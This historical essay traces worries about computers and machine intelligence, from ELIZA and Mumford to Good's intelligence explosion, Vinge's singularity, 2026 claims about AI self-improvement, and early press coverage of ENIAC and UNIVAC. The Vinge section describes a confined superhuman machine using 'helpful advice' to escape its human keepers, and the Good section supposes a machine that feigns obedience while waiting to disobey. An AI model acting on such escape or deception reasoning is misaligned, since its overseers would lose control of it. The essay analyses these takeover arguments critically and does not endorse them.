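Computers were spreading fast enough to make this a practical question. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Hong also describes a 1964 argument by the critic Lewis Mumford that adds to Johnson and Kobler's. Mumford wrote that large, centrally run systems had always had one serious weakness, their dependence on people who might resist or disobey, and that automation had removed it. A clerk who thinks an order is monstrous may lose the file or tell a newspaper. When a machine does the clerk's job, that check is lost, even if the organisation's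 leaders still make every decision.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser explained why a computer's neat answer might also be a bad one. He contrasted the computer's single-mindedness with human thought, which, as Burck reports his view, also grows with the whole person over a lifetime and is bound up with feelings. No existing or proposed program had either of these last two characteristics. "If machines really thought as men do," Neisser said, people would have no more reason to fear them than to fear men.

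A good manager given the same instructions as the machine in Wiener's bottle factory would also have wanted to keep his job, avoid looking foolish and have room to walk through the warehouse. Any of these motives might have led him to ask whether the owner really wanted so many bottles. Neisser pointed out that people expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in circumstances nobody foresaw, but can count on a computer only in situations its programmer anticipated.

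One researcher told Burck that Neisser was wrong to think anyone would want to copy human thinking in all its complexity. On this view, the machine's great merit is that irrelevant emotions and immoral drives do not affect it. That is surely right for some decisions, such as assigning seats on a train, which does not require complicated motives and which a person could use to favour his friends. The objection is weaker when people cannot write down everything that matters, because a machine will ignore whatever they omit and has no other motives that might make up for the omission.

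### ELIZA

Johnson and Kobler had offered a plausible story but little evidence. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later found some by accident. In 1966 he published an account of ELIZA, a program he had written at MIT that could hold a typed conversation in English. Its most famous role was a psychotherapist who mostly turned the patient's remarks into questions.

ELIZA looked for keywords and rearranged the sentence around them. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program found the words "you" and "me" and put whatever stood between them into a ready-made reply, giving "What makes you think I hate you?" This would have worked with any other verb and required no understanding of hatred. When the program found no keyword, it might ask the person to go on, or return to something mentioned earlier. Weizenbaum chose a therapist as the program's role because a therapist can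 show ignorance of almost anything without seeming stupid. If a patient talks about a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum described how people reacted to ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and must have known what it was, but after exchanging a few remarks with it, she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording conversations with ELIZA for study, people accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists thought such a program could become a nearly automatic form of treatment, and one group wrote that a single computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour.

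These stories show that people readily confide in a machine, sometimes even when they know how simple it is. They do not quite show deference. The secretary wanted privacy, and as far as anyone knows she didn't let ELIZA decide anything for her. The psychiatrists are better evidence of deference, because they were prepared to give a program a job that seems to require understanding, based on conversations in which it had understood nothing. All of this is anecdotal, and Weizenbaum told the stories to support an argument.

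He argued that people must distinguish judgement from calculation. A computer can reach a decision by following rules, but he thought that a judge or a therapist draws on having lived a human life, which no computer has done. He believed that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, however well the computers performed them, so he considered it the wrong question to ask whether computers could be made to produce such decisions. He would therefore have rejected Burck's claim that people would have no reason to regret following a machine with more brainpower than their own.

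Weizenbaum blamed deference to computers partly on a much older habit of treating every human problem as a technical one. By the time computers arrived, people already thought calculation gave better answers than judgment. He also blamed the programs themselves, because one programmer after another had patched many large systems over the years until nobody understood the whole. The people who used these systems could not check their reasoning, and the people who had written them had often left, so there might be nobody to question about a decision.

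People may defer to a machine because they can't understand it, and not only out of laziness. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT, argued that how far people are obliged to trust a system is strongly related to how incomprehensible it is. An official who can't follow a calculation has to accept the result or do without the system, and he may no longer have the staff to do without it. Wiener's two worries are therefore connected, because the less people understand what a machine is doing, the less able they are to correct it and the more they have to take on trust.

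Weizenbaum's most alarming example was the secret American bombing of Cambodia. Officials had arranged for the Pentagon's computers to turn true reports of the raids into false ones, and he wrote that senior members of the government believed the false reports because they came from a computer. The computer's reputation made it easier for some people to deceive others. Someone who wants power may find deference to machines very useful, since he can make his own decision look like a calculation. People would still be in control, but others would be mistaken about which people.

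### Competition and caution

Burck thought Johnson and Kobler's point was valid but one-sided. He wrote that they had argued from supposition rather than experience and had assumed that people would take the worst possible course. Some people in the computer business complained that the two must think computer owners were either very stupid or bent on destroying themselves.

He had several reasons for confidence. Most computers belonged to businesses, and a company that left its decisions to "the neat, clean, consistent judgments of a machine" would soon lose to smarter rivals. Military and computer experts were already studying the problems caused by the machines' speed. Programming forced people to state their problems more carefully than ever before, so they could hardly fail to notice what their programs left out. He also took the warnings themselves as evidence that people would heed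 them.

Competition works as a check where bad decisions soon cost money. Wiener's bottle manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the other manufacturers learn from it. Competition is a much weaker check on the highway department, which has no rival and whose mistakes harm the people who live beside the road. It also helps little if every firm in an industry relies on similar programs, because customers then have no better firm to go to. Competition may even encourage deference when a machine is usually right and much faster, since a company that stops to think about every answer will lose business to one that doesn't.

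The argument about careful programming applies mainly to the people who write the program. They may know what they left out of the highway calculation, but the official who receives the route five years later does not see those omissions.

A warning can be widely known and still have little effect. Weizenbaum's secretary already knew that ELIZA was a computer program. Still, Burck was right that people can respond to a danger once they recognise it. Robert Fano, who directed a large computer project at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report that trying to stop computers was like trying to keep a river from reaching the sea, but that people could build dams to control the flow. Wiener agreed that no one could destroy the knowledge of how to build the machines, but he added that people had shown restraint before and that nobody who makes a new weapon has to use it at once.

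War was the hardest case for Burck's reply. Each of two armed rivals may fear that it will lose the war if it waits for a human decision, and competition pushes both towards the faster machine. Businesses can learn from their failures because some survive to try again, but nuclear war had no experts, as Wiener told his interviewer, because nobody had any experience of it.

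## Machines that improve themselves: from the intelligence explosion to the singularity

The British statistician Irving John Good drew a very different lesson from the Cold War than Wiener had. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that "the survival of man" depended on building a machine far cleverer than any person, and building it early.

Good had been a codebreaker with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war. According to the film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good thought that problems such as the arms race and pollution needed better thinking than people could manage. In 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, and he came to believe that neural networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. The paper was based on talks he gave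 in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea further back, to something Good wrote in 1959.

### Good's argument

Most of the paper is a theory of how a brain might store and recall meanings, but people remember it for one paragraph, which makes the following argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
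2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

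The third step is sound, or nearly so. If people designed the machine and it is much better at design than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, unless they had already found the best possible design. Von Neumann had shown that a machine could build something more complicated than itself if it received a good enough plan from outside, whereas Good's machine would write the plan itself.

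Good was rather casual about building the first ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that this overlooked the intelligence explosion. If people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

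That is hard to believe. Twice the money might buy a machine that thinks twice as fast, or two machines, but two ordinary physicists are not equal to one Einstein. Vinge later made the same point by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

People often leave out the condition in the last step when they quote the paragraph. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, for example, ends the sentence at the last invention, which makes Good look much less worried than he was. The condition is also odd, because people would be asking the machine how to control it. They could not trust the advice if the machine were not docile, and they seem not to need it if the machine is. The condition makes sense if the danger lies in later machines, because people could ask the first one, while it is still obedient,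 how to keep its successors obedient. They would still have to know that it was obedient and not just waiting for a chance to disobey, and Good gave them no way to find out.

He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. One failed forecast doesn't refute his reasoning, since he claimed only better than even odds, but it suggests that he badly underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build.

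Good also changed his mind about whether to want an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, which apparently nobody read out, and his assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good quoted his old opening line about survival and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. Barrat and Pendleton are the only witnesses to this document, but Barrat quotes it at length and it sounds like Good.

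### Does each gain make the next one easier?

The weak point in the argument is the word "unquestionably". Good's definition guarantees one improvement, but an explosion requires a long series of them. Good offered no argument that each gain would make the next one easier to get, which is necessary for the series to speed up.

Suppose that a machine takes ten years to design another that is twice as capable, and that each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

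10 + 10*r* + 10*r*<sup>2</sup> + 10*r*<sup>3</sup> + …

If *r* is one half, the doublings take 10 years, 5 years, 2½ years and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 20 years. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 10 years. If *r* is 1.2, the machines keep improving, but the tenth doubling takes almost 52 years. Only the first case is an explosion in Good's sense, but all three are compatible with his first three steps.

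One reason to expect *r* to be greater than 1 is that designers make the easy improvements first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues measured how much harder computer chips had become to improve. The number of components on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

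The arithmetic still favours an explosion. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each needed only about 15 per cent more research than the last. If the researchers were programs running on the chips, the same budget would buy twice as many of them after each doubling. They would have 15 per cent more work to do, so the next doubling would take 1.15 ÷ 2, or about 0.57, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two years, the whole infinite series of doublings would be complete in less than five.

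That number isn't credible, because it assumes that chip research consists entirely of thinking, when engineers also have to build factories and wait for test results. If every generation needs at least six months of this, however clever the designers are, then capability can double at most twice a year. That would still be extremely fast, and people might well lose control along the way, but there would be no date on which everything happens at once. The argument therefore depends on practical matters that Good's definition doesn't cover, such as how long an experiment takes.

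### Growth that reaches infinity

An exponential curve stays finite at every date, however steep it gets. Yet people often call any fast growth exponential, including the kind that Good had in mind, and Vinge himself wrote of an "exponential runaway".

Let *I* stand for a machine's intelligence, and suppose for the moment that there is a sensible way to measure it. Growth is exponential if the rate of increase is proportional to *I*:

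d*I*/d*t* = *kI*

With *k* = 0.05 a year, *I* grows by about 5 per cent a year for ever. Now suppose that a more intelligent machine is also better at finding improvements, so that the percentage rate itself rises in proportion to *I*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*<sup>2</sup>

This equation implies that 1/*I* falls by *k* every year. If *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.05, 1/*I* falls from 1 to zero in 20 years, at which point *I* is infinite.

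| Year | *I* if d*I*/d*t* = 0.05*I* | *I* if d*I*/d*t* = 0.05*I*<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.7 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.7 | infinite |

The two curves start off growing at the same speed and are hard to tell apart for the first five years, when the first has reached 1.28 and the second 1.33. The second curve is the case in which *r* is one half, and it doubles after 10, 15 and 17½ years.

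Any power of *I* greater than 1 eventually produces an infinity, though a power of 1.1 takes 200 years to do so and a power of 2 takes 20. With a power below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate falls. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends on the exponent, which nobody in the 1960s had measured.

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who had been at Dartmouth in 1956, proposed a mechanism for this kind of growth in a 1985 paper, *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list it among the early discussions of an intelligence explosion. Solomonoff imagined people spending a fixed sum every year on machines that do computer science. More machines bring down the price of computing faster, and as the price falls, the same money buys more machines. If the number of machines is proportional to the computing power that a dollar buys, this gives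 the equation with *I*<sup>2</sup>. Solomonoff called the date at which the solution diverges the "infinity point". He took the infinity as a warning that the equations would stop being valid before that date, and did not expect anything to become infinite.

Measuring intelligence raises a further difficulty. Suppose a machine's score is instead defined as 1 − 1/*I*. The same machine's score now rises in a straight line, from 0 at the start to 0.5 in year 10 and 1 in year 20, with no sign of an explosion. A claim that intelligence will grow exponentially, or become infinite, therefore means very little until the speaker specifies the units. Solomonoff's computing power per dollar has natural units, but it plainly can't be infinite.

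### A doomsday that did not arrive

One famous forecast allows a test of this kind of curve, although it was about people. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a formula for the population of the world in *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that the following fitted them with a typical error of about 7 per cent:

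*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

Here *t* is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero late in 2026, which makes the population infinite. The paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November. That was a joke, since the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way, but Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to "cry extinction of the human race".

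The reasoning behind the formula resembles Solomonoff's. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a bigger population feeds itself better and grows faster. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this makes the rate of growth proportional to roughly the square of the population. This is the equation in the right-hand column above, with population in place of intelligence.

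The formula worked for a surprisingly long time. In 1987 *Science* printed a note by Stuart Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula did better than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and that the real population only began to fall behind it in about 1993.

| Middle of year | Formula | Actual population |
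|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |

A year before doomsday, the formula gives 179 billion people. The day came and went with about 8.3 billion. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who puts the peak of the growth rate in the early 1960s, very soon after the paper appeared. (The same article calls the model exponential. An exponential curve would have had no doomsday.)

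Von Foerster and his colleagues' forecast failed because it extrapolated population without limit, from under 3 billion to infinity. They had reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, but that figure counted calendar years from the birth of Christ. Formulas like theirs produce their most extreme values beyond the range of the data.

The good fit also made the date seem more certain than it was. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* invites readers to try a doomsday in about 2100 with a slightly larger exponent. That curve also fits reasonably well, so two thousand years of data were not enough to distinguish between dates more than seventy years apart.

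Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because food ran out or because anyone was "squeezed to death", the fate the paper had predicted for its readers' great-great-grandchildren. More people had meant faster growth for as long as richer societies also had larger surviving families, and this stopped being true while the curve still seemed to fit well. A forecaster who fits a similar curve to the progress of computers has to worry that an equally ordinary change, in the price of electricity or the supply of engineers, will end the trend in the same way. He can be fairly sure that something will end it before the curve reaches infinity. But the population did almost triple between 1960 and 2026, so the failure of the formula is no reason to expect little progress in computers.

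### How the word "singularity" reached computers

The word "singularity" has a confusing history because people have used it for several different ideas. Neither Good nor von Foerster introduced it to machine intelligence.

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is in an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958), a longtime friend of von Neumann, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence follows a remark by von Neumann that people might one day lose interest in science, and it does not mention thinking machines.

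Vinge later wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but the word may have been Ulam's, since he was summarizing a conversation and quoted none of it directly. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to almost every possible value without settling on any. If either man had that in mind, the comparison was more about unpredictability than about anything becoming infinite. That would also suit von Neumann's mood. Ulam recalled that von Neumann had wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after the Second World War.

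In an account reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, Vinge says he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he predicted in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". By this time he was borrowing from physics. The Long Now Foundation explains the metaphor with Stephen Hawking's remark that at such a point the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down.

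Vinge's concern in *Omni* was partly professional. Novelists who want to set a story a century or more ahead have to imagine characters cleverer than themselves, which they can't do. He joked that such a story needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

Ulam attributed the break to technology as a whole moving too fast, whereas Vinge attributed it specifically to something smarter than a human being. Vinge wrote in 1993 that without such an intelligence there would only be a glut of technical riches. Other writers soon lost the distinction. In a 1989 story in *Analog*, also in the dictionary, Marc Stiegler describes the singularity as a time when change is so rapid that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. By 1994 a science-fiction magazine was mocking the word as the symptom of an illness. As Barrat notes, Good never used the word,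 though his intelligence explosion is what most people now mean by it.

The different meanings can apply separately. A single machine cleverer than everyone could make the world unpredictable without any runaway growth. Machines could also improve at a steadily rising pace that forecasters track quite well.

### Vinge's four routes

In his 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

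- Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, that "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biological improvements to the human intellect.

The second of these joins the old idea of emergence to the singularity. In the 1950s some people had imagined that a single computer with enough parts would start to think. Vinge imagined this happening across separate machines all over the world. If networks spread into enough everyday devices, he wrote, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". The first superhuman mind would emerge without anyone having designed it, and runaway self-improvement would follow.

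Vinge did not explain how the network would wake, so Hillis's objection to critical mass applies here too. A large number of connections is not a reason to expect thought. But Vinge counted the users as part of the network, which makes a modest version of the idea much more plausible. He believed that the computer systems of 1993 would collapse under their own complexity without the "group mind" of USENET, a worldwide set of discussion groups where people helped each other solve technical problems. Such a group can work out more than any one member knows. This is emergence in the weaker sense, and it is fairly ordinary, since the same is true of a university. Vinge thought that the Internet was advancing fastest of the projects he discussed and might lead to the singularity first.

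The idea of a network waking up by accident fits less well with the intelligence explosion than it seems to. Good's machine can improve itself because it is better than its designers at design. Nobody would have designed the mind of a network that woke up by accident. It might be brilliant and still understand its own thinking no better than people understand theirs, so it would have to begin with the research at which everyone else had failed. It could perhaps grow by adding more computers, if size really was what had made it think.

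Vinge called the third route, and anything like it, intelligence amplification. He thought it would probably be easier than artificial intelligence, because people already have the abilities that are hardest to build into a machine. He had also hoped it would be safer, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure, because people evolved through millions of years of deadly competition and a machine built from scratch might be kinder.

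Vinge strongly doubted that superhuman machines could be controlled. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining them and examining what they produced before using it. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A weekend for the masters would be some 5,500 years for the prisoner, who would sooner or later offer "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge also thought that building strict rules into the machines would fail, because the rules would make them less capable and competitors would choose versions without such rules.

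The prisoner's advantage is real but depends on what he can learn. Someone with a few books and five thousand years might run out of useful things to think about, and he could not learn what his guards are like just by thinking faster. The argument about competition is stronger, and it is the one that changed Good's mind. Vinge even said that if the singularity can happen it will, even if every government is afraid of it. This underrates governments, at least if building such a machine takes an enormous, conspicuous factory, because a few states could agree to watch the factories. They could do very little about a machine that anyone can build at home.

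### What experts doubted

Vinge presented the case against his own view quite fairly. In August 1992 Thinking Machines, the maker of Hillis's Connection Machine, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, which would leave computers short by a factor of up to ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing a thousandfold gap takes 20 years and closing a gap of ten billion takes 66.

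Vinge wrote that the singularity might never come if the pessimists were right. Hardware would then stop improving early in the twenty-first century because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Vinge had himself found the weak premise in Good's argument, since in this scenario each improvement makes the next one harder and the machines are not intelligent enough to compensate.

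In 2008 and 2009, the AAAI, the main American association for AI researchers, looked into the matter through a panel of leading researchers. Its president, Eric Horvitz, brought the panel together, and it met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The panel members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. They suggested explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable, but they also wanted more research into ways of checking what complex systems might do, to avoid unpleasant surprises.

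The panel's opinion is good evidence of what well-informed people believed in 2009. It is weaker evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because the members had no measurements of self-improvement and, as researchers who wanted the public to stay calm, were not neutral. Specialists who answered anonymously were more divided. In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, 29 per cent thought it likely or quite likely, and 21 per cent put the chances at about even.

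### Self-improvement in late 2026

Several heads of AI companies now say that the event has begun. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. The metaphor makes his claim impossible to refute by observation, because according to physicists, a traveller who crosses the horizon of a large black hole notices nothing unusual.

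In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) thinks that people use "self-improvement" for several different achievements. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. It did what Samuel's checkers program had done, on a far larger scale, using a learning method that people designed and that never changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further by rewriting its own coding software, testing the result and keeping the changes that work, some of which also help it to make later changes. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches for better algorithms, including some for training the language model it is built on.

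The last of these is a loop of the kind Good described, but a weak one. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1 per cent, which is too small a gain to make the next one noticeably easier.

Klainerman compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory. Chemists can make many of the components of a cell, but they have not made them sustain one another. He thinks AI researchers have likewise improved the parts without producing a self-sustaining whole. Today's systems work towards objectives that people give them, so he also asks what score a machine could maximise that would lead it to discover calculus or evolution.

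The comparison usefully distinguishes improving a component under human direction from a process that keeps itself going, but it misleadingly suggests that an explosion requires people to be absent. If machines did most of the research and people supplied the occasional new concept, progress could still speed up enormously. Klainerman's question about calculus is also hard to answer about human beings, who did discover it.

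The companies' own figures suggest rapid change but are difficult to check. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In a less favourable independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

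In *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, Exame (September 2026) reported on a paper by more than twenty researchers, who wrote that some tentative extrapolations point to machines carrying out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Von Foerster's formula is a reason to treat that date with caution, though this forecast, unlike his, does not depend on anything becoming infinite.

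Even an accurate figure for the machines' share of research would not show that progress was accelerating. Suppose a project takes people a year, and machines take over 26 per cent of the work and finish it instantly. The rest still takes about nine months, so research goes about 35 per cent faster. At 90 per cent the project takes a tenth of the time, and at 99 per cent a hundredth. Nearly all of the possible acceleration therefore comes from handing over the last few tasks. At present those include choosing what to work on and deciding whether to believe the results, so a company that wanted to go a hundred times faster would have to give up most of its own checking.

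## Newspapers and computer makers, 1946–1970

Most people who worried about computers learned about them from newspapers and magazines and, from the early 1950s, television. Few had read Turing, Wiener or Good. Widespread coverage began on 14 February 1946, when the U.S. Army invited reporters to the University of Pennsylvania to see ENIAC.

### The unveiling of ENIAC

The Army and the university had good reasons to hold a dramatic press conference. The computer scientist C. Dianne Martin writes in *ENIAC* (1995) that leading designers of calculating machines at MIT, Harvard and Bell Laboratories considered the project foolish and a waste of government money. The university also wanted funds for the next machine, EDVAC. The Army and the university could use the press conference to answer the critics and win over taxpayers.

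Arthur Burks, a mathematician on the project, told the reporters that he was about to add 5,000 numbers, and pushed a button. ENIAC finished in one second, before they had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that takes 30 seconds to reach its target. The same calculation took a person with a desk calculator three days. If those were eight-hour days, ENIAC was more than 4,000 times as fast.

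The demonstration showed that the machine was quick, but it gave reporters little help in explaining what it was, and many of them fell back on the brain. The New York World-Telegram had "Magic Brain Spurs Science and Technology", and Philadelphia's Evening Bulletin had "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". In June the magazine Mechanix Illustrated printed a picture of ENIAC on top of a picture of a human brain. Newspapers passed over a group portrait of the eight men responsible for the machine and chose photographs of a huge room full of wires, switches and lights. The people in these look tiny, and to Martin they seem to be serving the machine, as in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. (ENIAC covered 1,500 square feet, so almost any photograph of the whole machine would have had this effect.)

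Some of the words that now sound most alarming were compliments. In a Washington Evening Star report reproduced in cablecarguy's *ENIAC 75* (2021), the Associated Press called ENIAC a "30-ton monster", but only to describe its size, and the headline was about the abacus. On 26 February the Los Alamos Times called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein". The now-famous phrase comes from the body of an article headed "Hill Men Helped Make ENIAC Atom-Conscious", although Ghosts of DC's *Washington’s First AI Panic Happened in 1950* lists it among the headlines. The writer admired the machine for doing in one step what would take a human brain countless "head-throbbing days", and for making none of the mistakes.

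The people behind ENIAC tried to correct this impression from the first day. The War Department cautioned that the machine did not replace creative human thinking. John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, told the *Baltimore Sun* much the same. He later wrote to a high-school student that a calculating machine can do arithmetic but not algebra, so bigger machines would increase the country's need to train people in mathematics. In Britain, the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, objected when *The Times* headlined a report based on his *Nature* article "An Electronic Brain". The paper printed his letter under the heading "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought".

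Government bodies and researchers shared the blame with journalists. In the same month, November 1946, a British government department announced Turing's planned computer in a press release that called it "a New Automatic Brain". Turing told a newspaper that the fashion for decrying human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism". The remark is surprising because within five years he was telling BBC listeners that machines might outthink them. In 1958, much of the excitement about the perceptron came from the Navy and from Rosenblatt himself.

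### What Martin's headlines show

Martin's paper draws on her broader 1993 study, "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine". For ENIAC, she used 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She found them in the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, among the documents of a lawsuit between the computer makers Sperry Rand and Honeywell. The newspapers came from all over the United States and included the Chicago Sun, the Oregonian and the Boston Herald. She sorted the headlines by the nouns, adjectives and verbs editors used for the machine.

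She does not report how often each kind of word occurred, but she lists 36 headlines as examples, in five groups.

| How the headline treats ENIAC | Number listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As a brain | 8 | "Computing Super-Brain Aids Army" |
| As a robot | 5 | "Robot to Yield Weather Data" |
| As fast and intelligent | 7 | "New Mechanical 'Einstein' Called Fastest Calculator" |
| As a person or creature | 5 | "Mechanical Quiz Kid" |
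| As a calculator or computer | 11 | "World's Fastest Calculator Cuts Year's Task to Hours" |

The largest group contains the dullest headlines, such as the New York Times's "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". One of the eight "brain" headlines, from the Baltimore Sun, only calls the machine the "brain child" of a local man, an ordinary expression for an invention. Several editors put "brain" in inverted commas, and others were plainly joking, like the one at the New York Post who wrote "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet". No editor suggested in any of the 36 headlines that the machine might hurt anyone or take charge of anything. Martin chose these examples to illustrate her categories, so the proportions may not hold for the coverage as a whole, but she would probably have included a frightening headline if she had found one.

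She concludes that newspapers shaped the public's idea of computers for decades. They raised hopes that the machines could not meet, and disappointment and even distrust followed. She cites opinion surveys, the latest from 1991, in which a significant number of people still thought of computers as awesome thinking machines.

The headlines promised a great deal, but they show only what editors printed. Martin has no evidence of what readers believed in 1946. Someone who told a pollster in 1963 that computers were strange and frightening might have got the idea from a film, or from a colleague whose office had just bought one. Martin cites the media researcher Joseph Klapper, who held that people interpret the news according to their friends, values and past experience, and that the press contributes to public attitudes but is not their main cause. Relying on headlines also leaves out "monster"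 and "Frankenstein", which appeared only in the text below them.

In March 1946, less than a month after ENIAC was unveiled, the Evening Bulletin ran a cartoon of government officials standing in front of the machine, waiting for it to solve a problem about the ratio of prices to wages. The cartoon joked about officials deferring to a computer, which is closer to the fear of takeover than any of the headlines are. It appeared sixteen years before Johnson and Kobler's article.

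Reporters soon wrote about computers' judgement as well as their speed. In June 1950 the National Bureau of Standards in Washington dedicated SEAC, a computer for the Air Force. According to Ghosts of DC, the New York Times called it an "electronic cerebrum" and added in a subheading that it "Can Remember and Decide". The subheading was correct if "decide" meant following a conditional branch, but few readers can have known what that was, so most could not have told how modest the claim was.

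### Whirlwind and UNIVAC on television

On 16 December 1951 Edward R. Murrow, the best-known journalist at CBS, showed viewers of *See It Now* Whirlwind, a computer at MIT funded by the Navy. Murrow announced that he would try to "interview" it with "considerable trepidation", and the words "Hello Mr Murrow" appeared on its screen. He then asked whether, like other delicate machinery, it had "a human element". The human element was Jay Forrester, the engineer in charge.

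An admiral set Whirlwind a problem about the speed and fuel consumption of a rocket. It printed the answer within seconds, and the admiral was pleased. Murrow confessed that he had understood neither the question nor the answer. He asked something simpler: if the Indians who sold Manhattan for $24 in 1626 had invested the money at 6 per cent, how much would they have now? The machine gave $4,027,727,000 and some odd cents. (Compound interest for 325 years comes to about $4.02 billion, so this was right to within roughly 0.1 per cent.)

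CBS had made clear that a human operated the computer, but Murrow's confession showed the audience that an intelligent layman had to take the expert's word for the result. A viewer could easily have come away less afraid of the machine but no more confident that they could question it.

In 1952 CBS hired a UNIVAC, made by Remington Rand, to forecast the presidential election between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. Sig Mickelson, the network's head of news, hoped that the novelty would attract viewers and give the programme "a promotional shot in the arm". He also suspected that the audience was not ready for too much high technology, so he chose to "humanise" the computer and treat it "gently and semihumorously". On election night, 4 November, the reporter Charles Collingwood asked UNIVAC for a prediction and, when none came, called it "very impolite". He was talking to a teletype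 machine, as the computer itself was in Philadelphia. The rival network NBC had a Monrobot, which it nicknamed Mike and described as a 1,000-pound colleague who could not lose weight.

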